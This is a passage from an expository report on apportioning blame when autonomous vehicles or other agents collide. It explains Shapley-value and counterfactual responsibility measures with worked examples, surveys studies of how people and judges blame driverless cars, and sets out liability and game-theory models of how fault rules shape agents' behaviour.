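Here $n$ is the number of agents, $G$ is any group that includes agent $i$, $|G|$ is its size, and $gb(G)$ is its blame. The bracket is the blame agent $i$ adds to the group by joining. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average blame agent $i$ adds, over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

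There is a good argument for this formula over others. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that it is the only one that meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large there.

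If the fishermen could have coordinated with no effort or expense, the group's blame would be 1, and by symmetry each fisherman's share would be 0.01. Each share is still very small, but the shares now add up to the group's total blame.

Efficiency is the condition most open to doubt. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among its members, just as no single ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour. A court dividing damages can't leave any of the loss unassigned, because someone has to bear every dollar of it. The economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez have applied the Shapley value to court cases in which the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier. Friedenberg and Halpern report that the results fit some earlier court decisions well.

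A committee vote illustrates the calculation. A bill needs four of seven votes to pass, but five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague was 60% likely to vote yes and that members could raise those chances by pressuring one another. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Her blame is about 0.073, out of 0.390 for the whole committee. If the cost had been only 500 units, her blame would be 0.120. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022 if she held the same beliefs, because she could have pressured the others.

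These figures are based on each member's own beliefs and costs, so they are not shares of a single total. To divide a bill with this method, a judge would first have to choose one set of beliefs for everyone.

Group blame suits some right-of-way clashes well. For example, if one robot yields to its left and another yields to its right, their makers could have agreed on a convention. How much blame the makers deserve depends largely on how hard it would have been to agree. It probably would not have been very hard for three robotaxi companies in one city.

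### Two cars in the snow

Luck also contributes to many crashes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow, with nothing to show which should go first. If neither stops, they crash. A car that brakes may still slide through, with a probability of 0.2 for one car (the good stopper) and 0.6 for the other (the poor stopper). In the example, neither car brakes, so they crash.

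One method measures responsibility by keeping some cars' actions as they actually happened and assuming that the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely.

| Cars held to not braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Good stopper only | 0.6 |
| Poor stopper only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley value then averages what each car's failure to brake adds to the risk, with equal weight on the case where the other car brakes and the case where it doesn't:

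$$\text{Good stopper: } \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.24+0.40=0.64$$

$$\text{Poor stopper: } \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.04+0.20=0.24$$

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for that part. As percentages of the attributable value, the shares are about 73% and 27%.

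Both agents made the same choice, but the good stopper gets more of the blame because its braking would have reduced the risk of a crash more. If the other agent did not brake, the good stopper could have cut the risk from 1 to 0.2, while the poor stopper could have cut it only to 0.6.

The measure also sensibly assigns no blame for bad luck. If both cars brake but slide into each other, both get zero blame. If the poor stopper brakes but slides, and the good stopper doesn't try to stop, the good stopper gets all of the 0.48 in blame that can be attributed.

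The poor stopper's lower share is less convincing if the car slides because its operator sent it out on worn tyres. If the operator had fitted good tyres, so that both cars had a 0.2 chance of sliding, and neither car braked, each would get a share of 0.48. Better tyres would therefore double the former poor stopper's share for the same failure to brake. This makes some sense, because failing to brake is less excusable when a car can stop. But the calculation starts at the junction, when the tyres have already been chosen. To hold the operator responsible for them, the model would have to include the earlier decision to send the car out.

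### What if the agent expected the other to yield?

The snow example has no rule about who should have gone first. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a right-of-way norm can affect the result through the agent's beliefs, because a clear norm makes it easier to predict what the other agent will do.

An invented example shows how this works. An agent goes first, believing with probability $q$ that the other will yield. If the other doesn't yield, they collide. Waiting would have removed the risk but cost a tenth of $N$. Going raised the risk by $1-q$, and the cost of waiting reduces the blame by a tenth, so

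$$db = 0.9\,(1-q)$$

If the norm is clear, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.009 when $q$ is 0.99, 0.09 when $q$ is 0.9, and 0.45 when $q$ is 0.5.

Ambiguity in a right-of-way rule counts against an agent that goes ahead, although people usually plead it as an excuse. Even if an agent can't tell which reading of the rule is right, knowing that other agents may use a different one gives it a reason to wait. Suppose one in three cars at a four-way stop follows the vehicle code's version of the tie-break rule and the rest follow the handbook's. A car that goes because the handbook gives it priority should then expect a conflict a third of the time, and its blameworthiness is 0.3. The same reasoning counts against the tanker's master at Jebel Ali.

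The result depends heavily on whose estimate of $q$ the judge uses. If software estimates $q$ at 0.99 when a reasonable agent would put it at 0.7, its blameworthiness is 0.009 using its own estimate and 0.27 using the reasonable agent's, thirty times as much. Using the software's own estimate would reward companies for building overconfident software. Friedenberg and Halpern leave the choice open.

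For a common situation such as a near tie, the reasonable $q$ could come from data on how often other vehicles yield. But there may be hardly any data on how one company's new software responds to another's. If competent engineers put $q$ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the answer ranges from 0.45 down to 0.09, and the formula can't reduce that range.

Two cars may also both go because each is 90% sure that the other will yield. Each then has a blameworthiness of 0.09, even though they crashed. As with the fishermen, a judge could instead look at the group and ask how much it would have cost the two companies to agree on who waits.

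### Scoring a recorded crash

Investigators usually have a recording of what the agents did, but not of what they believed. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates each agent's "degree of responsibility" from the recording alone. For each moment before the crash, the researchers imagine that some of the agents switch to their safest action while the others do what they actually did. From the next moment on, every agent acts as safely as possible. The researchers calculate the risk of a crash for different groups of switching agents, add up the results over time, and use the Shapley value to turn them into shares of responsibility that add up to 1.

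For the snowy junction, treated as a single decision, this method gives the same 73% and 27%. Its shares always add up to 100%, though, so the agents are also blamed for the 12% that was bad luck. That is convenient for dividing a bill, but it hides how much of the crash anyone could have prevented.

The researchers tested their method on three types of crash from federal records, which they recreated in a driving simulator:

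| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle, with an SUV in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 |

The method splits fault equally in the U-turn crash because it is based only on whether each vehicle could have prevented the crash by stopping, and both could have. Most drivers would object and put most of the fault on the car, since someone making a U-turn is normally expected to give way to traffic going straight. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out law and convention.

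The truck's zero share of the blame is questionable for a different reason. The model only allowed the truck to continue in its lane, so the truck could not prevent the crash. If the model had let it brake in time, its share might well have been half, like the motorcycle's. Someone had to decide that a truck on a highway need not brake for a merging car, which was in effect a decision about right of way.

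### Taking away the other agent's options

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how much one agent restricts another, whether or not they collide. They count the moves that agent $j$ can make without a collision, and compare agent $i$'s actual move with a default move that the norm prescribes for it:

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j}=\frac{n_j(\text{default}_i)-n_j(\text{actual}_i)}{n_j(\text{default}_i)}$$

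Here $n_j$ is the number of safe moves left to $j$ when $i$ makes the move in brackets. A score of 1 means $i$ left $j$ no safe move, and a negative score means $i$ gave $j$ more room than the norm required.

In the simplest example, two agents are in a lane with one free space between them, and both move into it. The agent on the left has less room behind it. If the default is to stay put, the right agent's move cuts the left agent's safe moves from four to three, a score of 0.25. The left agent's move cuts the right agent's safe moves from six to five, a score of 0.17. The right agent is somewhat more responsible for the collision because it removed a larger share of the other's safe moves.

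If the norm is instead that both agents should move one space to the right, the left agent's score falls to zero, because it did exactly that. The right agent's score rises to 0.4, because the left agent would have had five safe moves instead of three if the right agent had also moved right. The moves and the collision are the same as before, so the scores changed only because the norm did.

George and colleagues' measure takes norms into account, which is an advantage over measures that ignore them. They assume that every agent knows its default move and that nobody would collide if all of them made it. When the norm is ambiguous and two companies disagree about who should wait, their agents have different defaults, and each company can calculate a score that favours its own agent.

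The measure could also help with standoffs, where there is no crash. A Cybercab in Austin could not move because one Waymo faced it from the wrong side of the road and another had come up behind it. The measure could score how much each Waymo had boxed it in. But the second Waymo might well get a positive score for stopping normally behind the Cybercab, so a positive score should not always be treated as a fault.

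### Five ways to divide the same loss

Even if everyone agrees on the facts and the model, there is more than one way to calculate each agent's share of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five methods, including a new one they call average participation. The agents are blamed for a loss, defined as the gap between how well they did together and how well they could have done.

| Rule | An agent's blame | Can the total exceed the loss? | Does doing better never increase blame? |
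|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What it could have saved by changing alone | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | What it adds to a group's possible savings, averaged over all joining orders | No, it equals the loss | No |
| Banzhaf index | The same, but with equal weight on every group | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | As much blame in total as possible, without any group getting more than it could have saved | No | No |
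| Average participation | An equal part of what each group could have saved, split among members who make a difference | No | Only if the same agents still make a difference |

In one test of these rules, four simulated agents lost points unless enough of them moved to the lower level of a track, and none ever did. When any one agent could have prevented the loss, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss. When preventing the loss took two agents, marginal contribution assigned no blame to anyone, as in the fishermen example. Max-efficient rationality also assigned none in that case, while the Banzhaf index assigned more than the loss. Average participation never exceeded the loss, but it assigned much less blame as the number of agents needed increased. The Shapley value always assigned total blame equal to the loss.

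The last column of the table matters if agents plan around the blame they expect. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee all four of these conditions: the total blame equals the loss, equal contributors get equal blame, agents that make no difference get none, and doing better never increases an agent's blame. Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other pair earns 0.9.

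If both agents choose 0, they lose the 2 they could have earned. Either could have saved it alone, so each gets a blame of 1. If one agent had chosen 1 instead, the pair would have earned 0.9 and lost only 1.1. But the other agent could then no longer have improved the result, so it would get no blame, and the agent that chose 1 would get all 1.1 even though it did better.

Similarly, if one of two cars takes a partial precaution that makes a crash less likely but also makes the other car's brakes useless, the first car's blame for the remaining risk could go up.

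Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a judge who has only an estimate of how each agent behaves. Applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Their cautious alternative gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following William Blackstone's principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. This method never assigns too much blame as long as the agents' actual behavior is within the range considered.

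A judge could treat an ambiguous norm in the same way and use the 0.09 that follows from the highest reasonable $q$. However, that leaves part of the loss unassigned, and a passenger with a broken wrist still has to be paid. The researchers also warn that too little blame encourages bad behaviour. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and his principle is less persuasive when two companies are dividing damages, because reducing one company's share increases the other's.

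### How much depends on the model

Small modelling choices, such as how to describe the harm, can change the shares a great deal. A broader description of an avoidable harm can lower an agent's responsibility, although Mu and Najib state that it never does. Suppose two cars with perfect brakes both drive into a junction and crash. If the harm is that both cars were in the junction, each gets 0.5. If the harm is that the *first* car was in the junction, which is a broader description, the second car gets zero, because it could not have kept the first car out. A lawyer could exploit this by choosing the description that suits the client.

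The modeller must also choose how finely to divide space and time. Niu and colleagues divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide, and assumed that every manoeuvre succeeds. This model is adequate for showing whether a car could have stopped before hitting a pedestrian, but it could not represent two cars reaching a four-way stop 0.2 seconds apart.

Finer models take more computing. So do more agents, because the Shapley value needs a figure for every possible group of them. Three cars can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but twenty can form more than a million. In Niu and colleagues' tests, the two crashes with two vehicles took 3 seconds or less to analyze, while the one with three took 88. Triantafyllou and colleagues' cautious method took about 92 seconds for four agents in a very simple world, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value. Mu and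 Najib prove that their calculation needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it may still be slow.

This matters little for a collision between two cars, where a court could wait days for an answer, but it would matter for the San Francisco blackout, when hundreds of Waymo cars were on the streets.

Niu and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One ignores distant agents, which is reasonable if their influence fades quickly enough with distance. The other divides responsibility only among agents that could have made things noticeably safer by acting differently on their own. This is fast, but it can miss agents that could have prevented the harm only by acting together. In the lake example, it would clear all 100 fishermen before calculating any shares.

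### Blaming the driver who obeyed the law

The most serious objection is that a measure based only on outcomes can give more blame to a driver who obeyed the law than to one who broke it. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a junction, both under the speed limit. One went through a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the accident. The other obeyed the law but could probably have avoided the accident by speeding, and so would get more of the blame if only outcomes counted.

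That example is contrived, since stopping at a stop sign usually does prevent a collision. The snowy junction is more realistic. If the car that is worse at stopping has a stop sign and ignores it, Mu and Najib's method still assigns it a share of 0.24 and the car with priority 0.64. On a dry road, if each car has the same 1% chance of failing to stop, the shares are equal.

If only lawful alternatives count, nobody is blamed for failing to speed. This resolves the original example but not the snowy one, because the car with priority could lawfully have braked.

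Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that outcomes and rules are complementary, and that judging only by rules has its own problems, since avoiding a crash may matter more than staying under the speed limit. George and colleagues' measure has this difficulty because, by definition, it assigns an agent that makes its prescribed move no responsibility for restricting others. A car with priority that saw the other coming and had plenty of room to brake would get zero, contrary to the principle that right of way is given, not taken.

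Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does better here, and its results seem right, because the stop sign changes what each driver can expect. On the dry road, the driver with priority can be 99% confident that the other will stop. If braking costs a tenth of $N$, this driver's blameworthiness is about 0.009. The other driver should expect the car with priority to keep going, so ignoring the sign makes a crash nearly certain, and that driver's blameworthiness is about 0.89. On the snowy road, a driver with priority who knows that the other car has a 60% chance of sliding through can't rely on the sign, so this driver's blameworthiness for not braking is about 0.43.

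But expectations can't fully replace rules. Suppose one company's cars push in at every junction, and other vehicles have learned to let them. The company can then be 99% confident, correctly, that others will yield, so when one occasionally doesn't, the company's blameworthiness is again about 0.009. Using a reasonable agent's beliefs doesn't help, because the company's belief is already reasonable. To blame the company properly, a judge has to say that it had no right to make others yield, and the formula doesn't represent such rights. Friedenberg and Halpern leave legal norms of this kind to future work.

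British courts weigh causation and blameworthiness separately, which suggests a more modest use for these formulas. A calculation like Mu and Najib's could inform a judge's view of causation, but the judge would still have to decide how badly each party broke the rules and how to weigh the two together. If the norm is so unclear that each agent should have expected the other to yield only half the time, both get 0.45 for going ahead, and the loss is split equally.

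## How do people apportion blame when a machine was driving?

Whether a person or a machine was driving may affect how badly a judge or jury thinks a car behaved. In experiments where a person and a machine share control of one car and both make a mistake, participants tend to blame the person more. When a machine drives alone, they tend to blame it more than they would blame a human driver for doing the same thing.

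### One car with two drivers

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who helped devise the blameworthiness formula, also co-wrote *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020), which reports five experiments on how ordinary people assign blame. In them, Americans read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver drove the car, while a second monitored the first and could take over. Either could be a human or a machine.

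In one version of the story, the first driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into the pedestrian. In another, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved, from 0 to 100. In the first three experiments they also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Some participants rated the car's manufacturer instead of the machine.

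When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, and whether it was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both did, people blamed the human more:

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | One avoidable death | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | One avoidable death | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Five deaths instead of one | 3.6 |
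| 4 | 375 | One death, told as a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same news article | 2.6 |

The last two experiments used the same materials and differed mainly in their participants, who were paid online workers in the fourth and a nationally representative sample in the fifth. The effect may therefore be real but very small among Americans in general.

The first experiment also included cars with two human drivers and cars with two programs. When both drivers were programs and both made a mistake, each program's average rating was 68. A program that made the same mistake alongside a human averaged 57 as the main driver and 53 as the backup. The gap therefore seems to arise because people blame a machine less when they can also blame a human.

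Awad and Levine worry that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers for this reason. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver, but it also awarded large punitive damages against Tesla.

### The same mistake by a person and by a machine

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, compared cars with only one driver, either a person or a machine. They asked 206 people in Britain to imagine being a passenger in six incidents. In one, a child ran out from between parked cars, and the vehicle swerved and hit one of the cars. The researchers told half the participants that an autonomous system was driving and the other half that an experienced person was. They described both as having an "impeccable safety record".

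Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six incidents. The effect was modest, explaining about 4% of the variation in how much blame different participants gave, and it disappeared when the incident ended in a near miss.

The exception was a scenario in which a vehicle passed a stopped bus and pedestrians stepped out from in front of the bus. Participants blamed a human driver more than a machine in this case. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to know that passengers often cross the road after getting off a bus, but expect a machine to react faster when something happens without warning.

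They tested this on another 200 people by changing the warning signs that a pedestrian might step out. In one story, pedestrians stepped out from in front of either a bus or a lorry. In a second, a pedestrian at the kerb faced either towards the road or away from it before stepping out. Participants blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. This effect was also small, and only just statistically significant.

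If the explanation is right, people might forgive a driverless car for not knowing that local drivers ignore the written rule at a particular junction. They might be less forgiving if it failed to brake when another car suddenly pulled out.

*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most like a right-of-way dispute. In it, 2,647 English speakers from several countries read about a taxi that hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. The taxi either had a human driver or drove itself. The researchers deliberately left it unclear what had happened.

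At this stage, participants rated the driverless taxi's blame at an average of 64.0 out of 100 and the human driver's at 59.8. They then learned whether the taxi or the human driver wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could foresee it, was good at driving and tried to prevent it. The average rating rose to about 73, and the difference between human and machine disappeared.

So people may assume the worst about a machine mainly when they don't know the facts. That would hurt operators when the facts stay in dispute, as they might at the four-way stop. But the experiment is weak evidence about cases where the facts are clear, because about half the participants read that the taxi had hit the other car on purpose, which is hard to imagine a real driverless taxi doing.

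Participants gave clearly less blame to a taxi that had tried to avoid the crash. This fits the principle that a driver with priority must still brake if possible. More surprisingly, they gave about 5 points less blame to good drivers than to bad ones, whereas in the calculation for two cars in the snow, the car that is better at stopping gets more blame. The two results may not conflict, since the experiment described general driving skill and not the ability to avoid this particular crash.

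### Who else do people blame?

Stojilović and colleagues also asked participants how much they blamed other parties. The taxi company got 68 points of blame when the taxi drove itself and 35 when a human drove it, a far larger difference than the one between the drivers. The driverless taxi's programmer got 71 and its manufacturer 66, while a human driver's instructor got 21. Participants also gave the injured driver of the other car slightly more blame when the taxi was driverless, 26 points compared with 21.

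In the driverless taxi crash, the blame ratings for the company, programmer, manufacturer and injured driver add up to 231, excluding the taxi itself. People can evidently blame several parties heavily for the same crash. A court has to make the shares of fault add up to 100%, so these ratings don't show how the same people would divide the damages.

For *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), Elin Pöllänen and colleagues asked 396 people to assign blame for crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian. Blame could go to the vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, participants put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. The government also got more blame when the crash was severe.

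People still assign a little blame to occupants who cannot control a driverless car. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, after each vehicle had injured a pedestrian in the same way. None of the three could control the vehicle, but participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger.

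They expected these occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using a driverless car, though they did not think the occupants had more control. That expectation is harsh for someone who has only ordered a taxi, and it may become less common as robotaxis become ordinary.

### Crashes that the driverless car did not cause

People sometimes blame a driverless car even when someone else caused the crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused a crash in a realistic driving simulator. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those who used an autonomous system blamed the system. In a study by Liu, Du and Xu, participants who read about a crash held a driverless car more responsible than a human-driven one, even when a third party had caused it.

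Marchant (2020) expects lawyers to use this tendency. A driverless car can avoid many crashes that a human driver could not, so in almost any crash a lawyer may be able to argue that the car should have noticed and avoided the danger. He therefore thinks manufacturers will often be liable for crashes their cars did not cause. This could matter a great deal to Waymo, whose cars are often hit from behind.

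Blaming the car is fair if it could have avoided the crash, but not if people are crediting it with abilities it doesn't have. A recording could show that the car had no room to move, but a jury would still have to accept that no better-designed car could have done more.

### Do judges do better?

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 967 American and Canadian judges, most of whom were attending training conferences. In the first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either the human driver's vision or the driverless taxi's sensors. The judges also read that human-driven and driverless taxis had similar accident rates.

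On average, the judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it was driverless and 43% when a person was driving it. In the states where the researchers ran this experiment, someone with more than half of the fault recovers nothing. A pedestrian who got the average result would therefore recover 52% of her losses if the taxi was driverless, but nothing if a person was driving it. Under California's rule, she would recover 52% in the first case and 43% in the second.

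The human driver's name also affected how much blame they received. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers gave the driver one of three names. The judges put an average of 39% of the fault on Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie, compared with 52% on the driverless taxi. The difference between Bonnie and the taxi was small enough to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the taxi company had admitted full liability for hitting a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 if the taxi was driverless and $256,000 if it had a human driver. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 for both. But 21 judges awarded nothing when a human drove, compared with nine when the taxi was driverless. The difference between the two conditions was still significant in an analysis that reduced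 the influence of the largest awards.

Rachlinski and Wistrich call both results bias, although the difference in damages is much harder to defend than the difference in fault. A judge might reasonably think that engineers who had months to prepare for glare were more at fault than a driver who had a moment to react. But the pedestrian's pain was the same in both cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined that the self-driving car hit harder, since human drivers often brake just before a crash, or may have used the award to punish the company.

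The judges read about a page of facts and heard no arguments from lawyers. At a real trial, the taxi company could show how its sensors worked and why the glare was hard to anticipate, which might narrow the gap.

### Why do the results conflict?

Experiments on shared control differ on whether people blame the human or the machine more. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that people blame the machine more when the car is partly automated, apparently based on a study by Liu and Du. In that study, either the human or the machine was solely responsible for the crash, whereas Awad and Levine found that people blamed the human more when both had made a mistake.

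That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and Levine found no reliable gap in either direction when only one driver made a mistake. The wording may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du described the machine's error as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". A malfunction sounds like something the maker should have fixed, while nearly every driver has been inattentive at some point. Awad and Levine, by contrast, described the same action whether a human or a machine was driving.

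Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest another explanation, that people consider the machine the better driver and so blame a human who overrides it or fails to supervise it properly. If so, people should blame a human who wrongly overrode a machine more than a machine that wrongly overrode a human, but Awad and Levine found no reliable difference. Their ratings of cars with two programs suggest a simpler explanation, that people blame the machine less when a human is also at fault. In the experiments with judges, the only other person at fault was a pedestrian, who had no responsibility for how the taxi drove.

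### When both drivers are machines

None of these experiments involves a collision between two driverless cars. The two programs that Awad and Levine tested were in the same car, and the other car in the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues had a human driver. None of the stories involves a dispute about which rule gave someone priority, either. In some, it is unclear what happened or how careless a third party was, but none has two drivers who each followed a reasonable reading of the rule.

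If both cars were driverless, a general tendency to blame machines would not favour either company. It might still increase the total the two companies owed an injured passenger, as it increased the judges' awards. The findings on shared control could matter when only one of the machines had a human supervisor. In the Los Angeles collision, for example, people might blame the delivery robot less because a remote worker was controlling it. This would probably not help Serve much if it also had to pay for the worker's mistakes.

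Researchers could directly test how people assign blame when right-of-way is ambiguous by describing the crash at the four-way stop and giving some participants the handbook's rule, some the vehicle code's and some both. Each participant would then divide 100% of the fault between the two companies. If those who had read both rules mostly chose an equal split, that would suggest people treat ambiguity as a reason to share the loss. If they put more fault on the company whose car had less to lose by waiting, they would be judging which car should have been more cautious instead of which had priority.

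## How does the way blame is shared change how agents behave?

A company that can predict how courts will divide the blame for a crash can program its agents accordingly. Rules about blame therefore affect how many crashes happen, as well as who pays for them. When a right-of-way norm is unclear, making the party at fault pay can cause crashes, because each company may expect the other to be found at fault.

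### A game of going and waiting

In this invented game, two agents reach a contested space at the same time, and each must go or wait without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives the first agent's loss, then the second's.

| | Second agent goes | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent goes | 20, 20 | 0, 1 |
| First agent waits | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose nothing distinguishes the agents and each pays for its own damage. In the symmetric equilibrium, both go with the same probability $p$, and neither can lower its expected cost by changing. Going and waiting must then cost the same on average:

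$$20p = p + 2(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{2}{21}$$

Both agents go and crash in about 0.9% of meetings, and both wait in about 82%. Together they lose an average of 3.81 per meeting, mostly from standoffs like the one between three robotaxis in Austin.

Now suppose the agent at fault pays the whole 40. If each agent thinks there is an even chance that the rule favours it, it still expects a crash to cost it 20 and behaves as before. But if each is 90% sure of being favoured, it expects a crash to cost only 4. Solving $4p = p + 2(1-p)$ gives $p = 0.4$, and crashes rise to 16%.

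| How sure each agent is that the rule favours it | Chance that each goes | Crashes | Standoffs | Average loss per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 3.81 |
| 70% | 15% | 2.4% | 72% | 4.07 |
| 90% | 40% | 16% | 36% | 8.32 |
| 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40 |

At most one of the agents can be right about the rule, but when both are 90% sure they are right, each expects to lose only 1.6 per meeting, less than the 1.9 it lost when each paid for its own damage. Both companies would think the fault rule had saved them money until they had paid for a few crashes. Overconfidence causes the harm, since two agents that each put their chances of being right at 50% crash no more often than before.

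A clear rule prevents both crashes and standoffs. Suppose it gives the first agent priority and makes the second pay for any crash. The first agent then loses nothing by going, whatever the second does, so it goes. The second would lose 1 by waiting or 40 by crashing, so it waits. The total loss is 1 per meeting. A convention could achieve the same result without liability, but the opposite convention would be just as stable, so the agents would have to know which one was in force.

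The weakness of this solution is that the first agent has no financial reason to brake if the second goes by mistake.

### Who has a reason to be careful?

Most economic models of liability cover how much care people take but leave out who has the right of way. In the standard model, from the American legal economist Steven Shavell, two parties can each take costly precautions that make an accident less likely, with diminishing returns. Under a negligence rule, the injurer takes the required care because that is cheaper than paying damages. The victim then expects to bear the loss from any accident that still happens, and so takes care too.

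Shavell's 1980 model added how much each party engages in a risky activity, such as how many miles a person drives. A court can judge whether someone drove carelessly but would struggle to judge whether the trip was worth making. So only the party that pays for accidents when nobody is at fault has a reason to drive less.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, extend this model to an operator, a victim and a robot's maker. Careless operators pay for the harm they cause, and careless victims bear their own losses. The maker pays for everything else, even if the robot had no defect. The total cost to society, before counting the benefits of using the robot, is

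$$\frac{wz}{r}\,P(x,y)\,L + wx + zy + r$$

where

- $w$ and $z$ are how much the operator and the victim do the activity
- $x$ and $y$ are how much care they take each time
- $P(x,y)$ is the probability of an accident, which falls as either takes more care
- $L$ is the loss from an accident
- $r$ is what the maker spends on research, which makes every later use of the robot safer.

Suppose $wz\,P(x,y)\,L$ is 100. The best research budget is then 10, which leaves an expected accident loss of 10. A maker that expected to pay only a quarter of the losses would spend 5, leaving an expected loss of 20 and raising the total cost of research and accidents from 20 to 25. A maker that pays for all the remaining accidents chooses the best budget itself, so a court need not work out how much research would have been reasonable.

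The drawback is that operators and victims who take enough care pay nothing for accidents, so they expose themselves to the risk too often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers could charge operators by the mile or by the operation, which would pass on the cost of the extra risk. Makers couldn't charge a pedestrian this way, though, if the pedestrian has no contract with anyone.

The maker would also pay for "design limitations", cases where a robot meets a circumstance its designers did not foresee and behaves badly. A junction where two rules conflict would often fit that description. The maker could not escape liability by showing that it had interpreted the rule reasonably, so it would have a strong reason to look for such junctions in advance.

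However, the model assumes that a human operator has some control, so it excludes fully autonomous robots. It also includes only one manufacturer. When two companies' cars collide, the law has to divide the loss between the companies. If each pays half, each has too little reason to fund research that would prevent the whole loss.

Shavell later proposed a way around this. As Guerra and colleagues describe it, automated vehicles would be strictly liable, with damages payable to the state. Both parties to a crash can then face its full cost, because neither compensates the other. In the game, each agent would bear its own loss of 20 and pay another 20 to the state. Crashes would fall from 0.9% to about 0.2% of meetings, but standoffs would rise from 82% to 90%, because the rule makes both agents more careful without settling whose turn it is. The average loss would still be about 3.81.

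Guerra and colleagues object that Shavell's proposal leaves victims uncompensated and with little reason to sue. They prefer that the maker pay the victim.

### Careful cars and careless people

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model roads that people share with driverless cars. A lawmaker first sets how much care is expected of each. A single carmaker then chooses how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers decide how careful to be after seeing what kind of car they have met. The model assumes that a given level of care costs the carmaker less than it costs a person.

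After a crash between a human and a driverless car, the human driver's share of the loss is

$$s_H=\frac{\sigma_H/c_H}{\sigma_H/c_H+\sigma_A/c_A}$$

where $c$ is the care that the human ($H$) or the driverless car ($A$) took and $\sigma$ is the care that the law expects. If the law expects the same of both and the human takes half as much care as the car, the human pays two thirds.

In the main simulation, human drivers took less care around driverless cars than around each other. As driverless cars grew to about 70% of traffic, the maker bought better sensors, and human drivers took even less care. The total crash rate still fell, because the cars' extra care more than made up for this.

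That result depends on the maker's priorities. When the maker gave far more weight to the cost of sensors, its cars became less careful than human drivers. Adding more of these cars then made the roads more dangerous until they made up about 40% of traffic.

The best legal standard also changed with the share of driverless cars. It was stricter on human drivers while driverless cars were in the minority, and stricter on the cars once they were in the majority. When the law was five times as strict on the cars from the start, human drivers always took little care.

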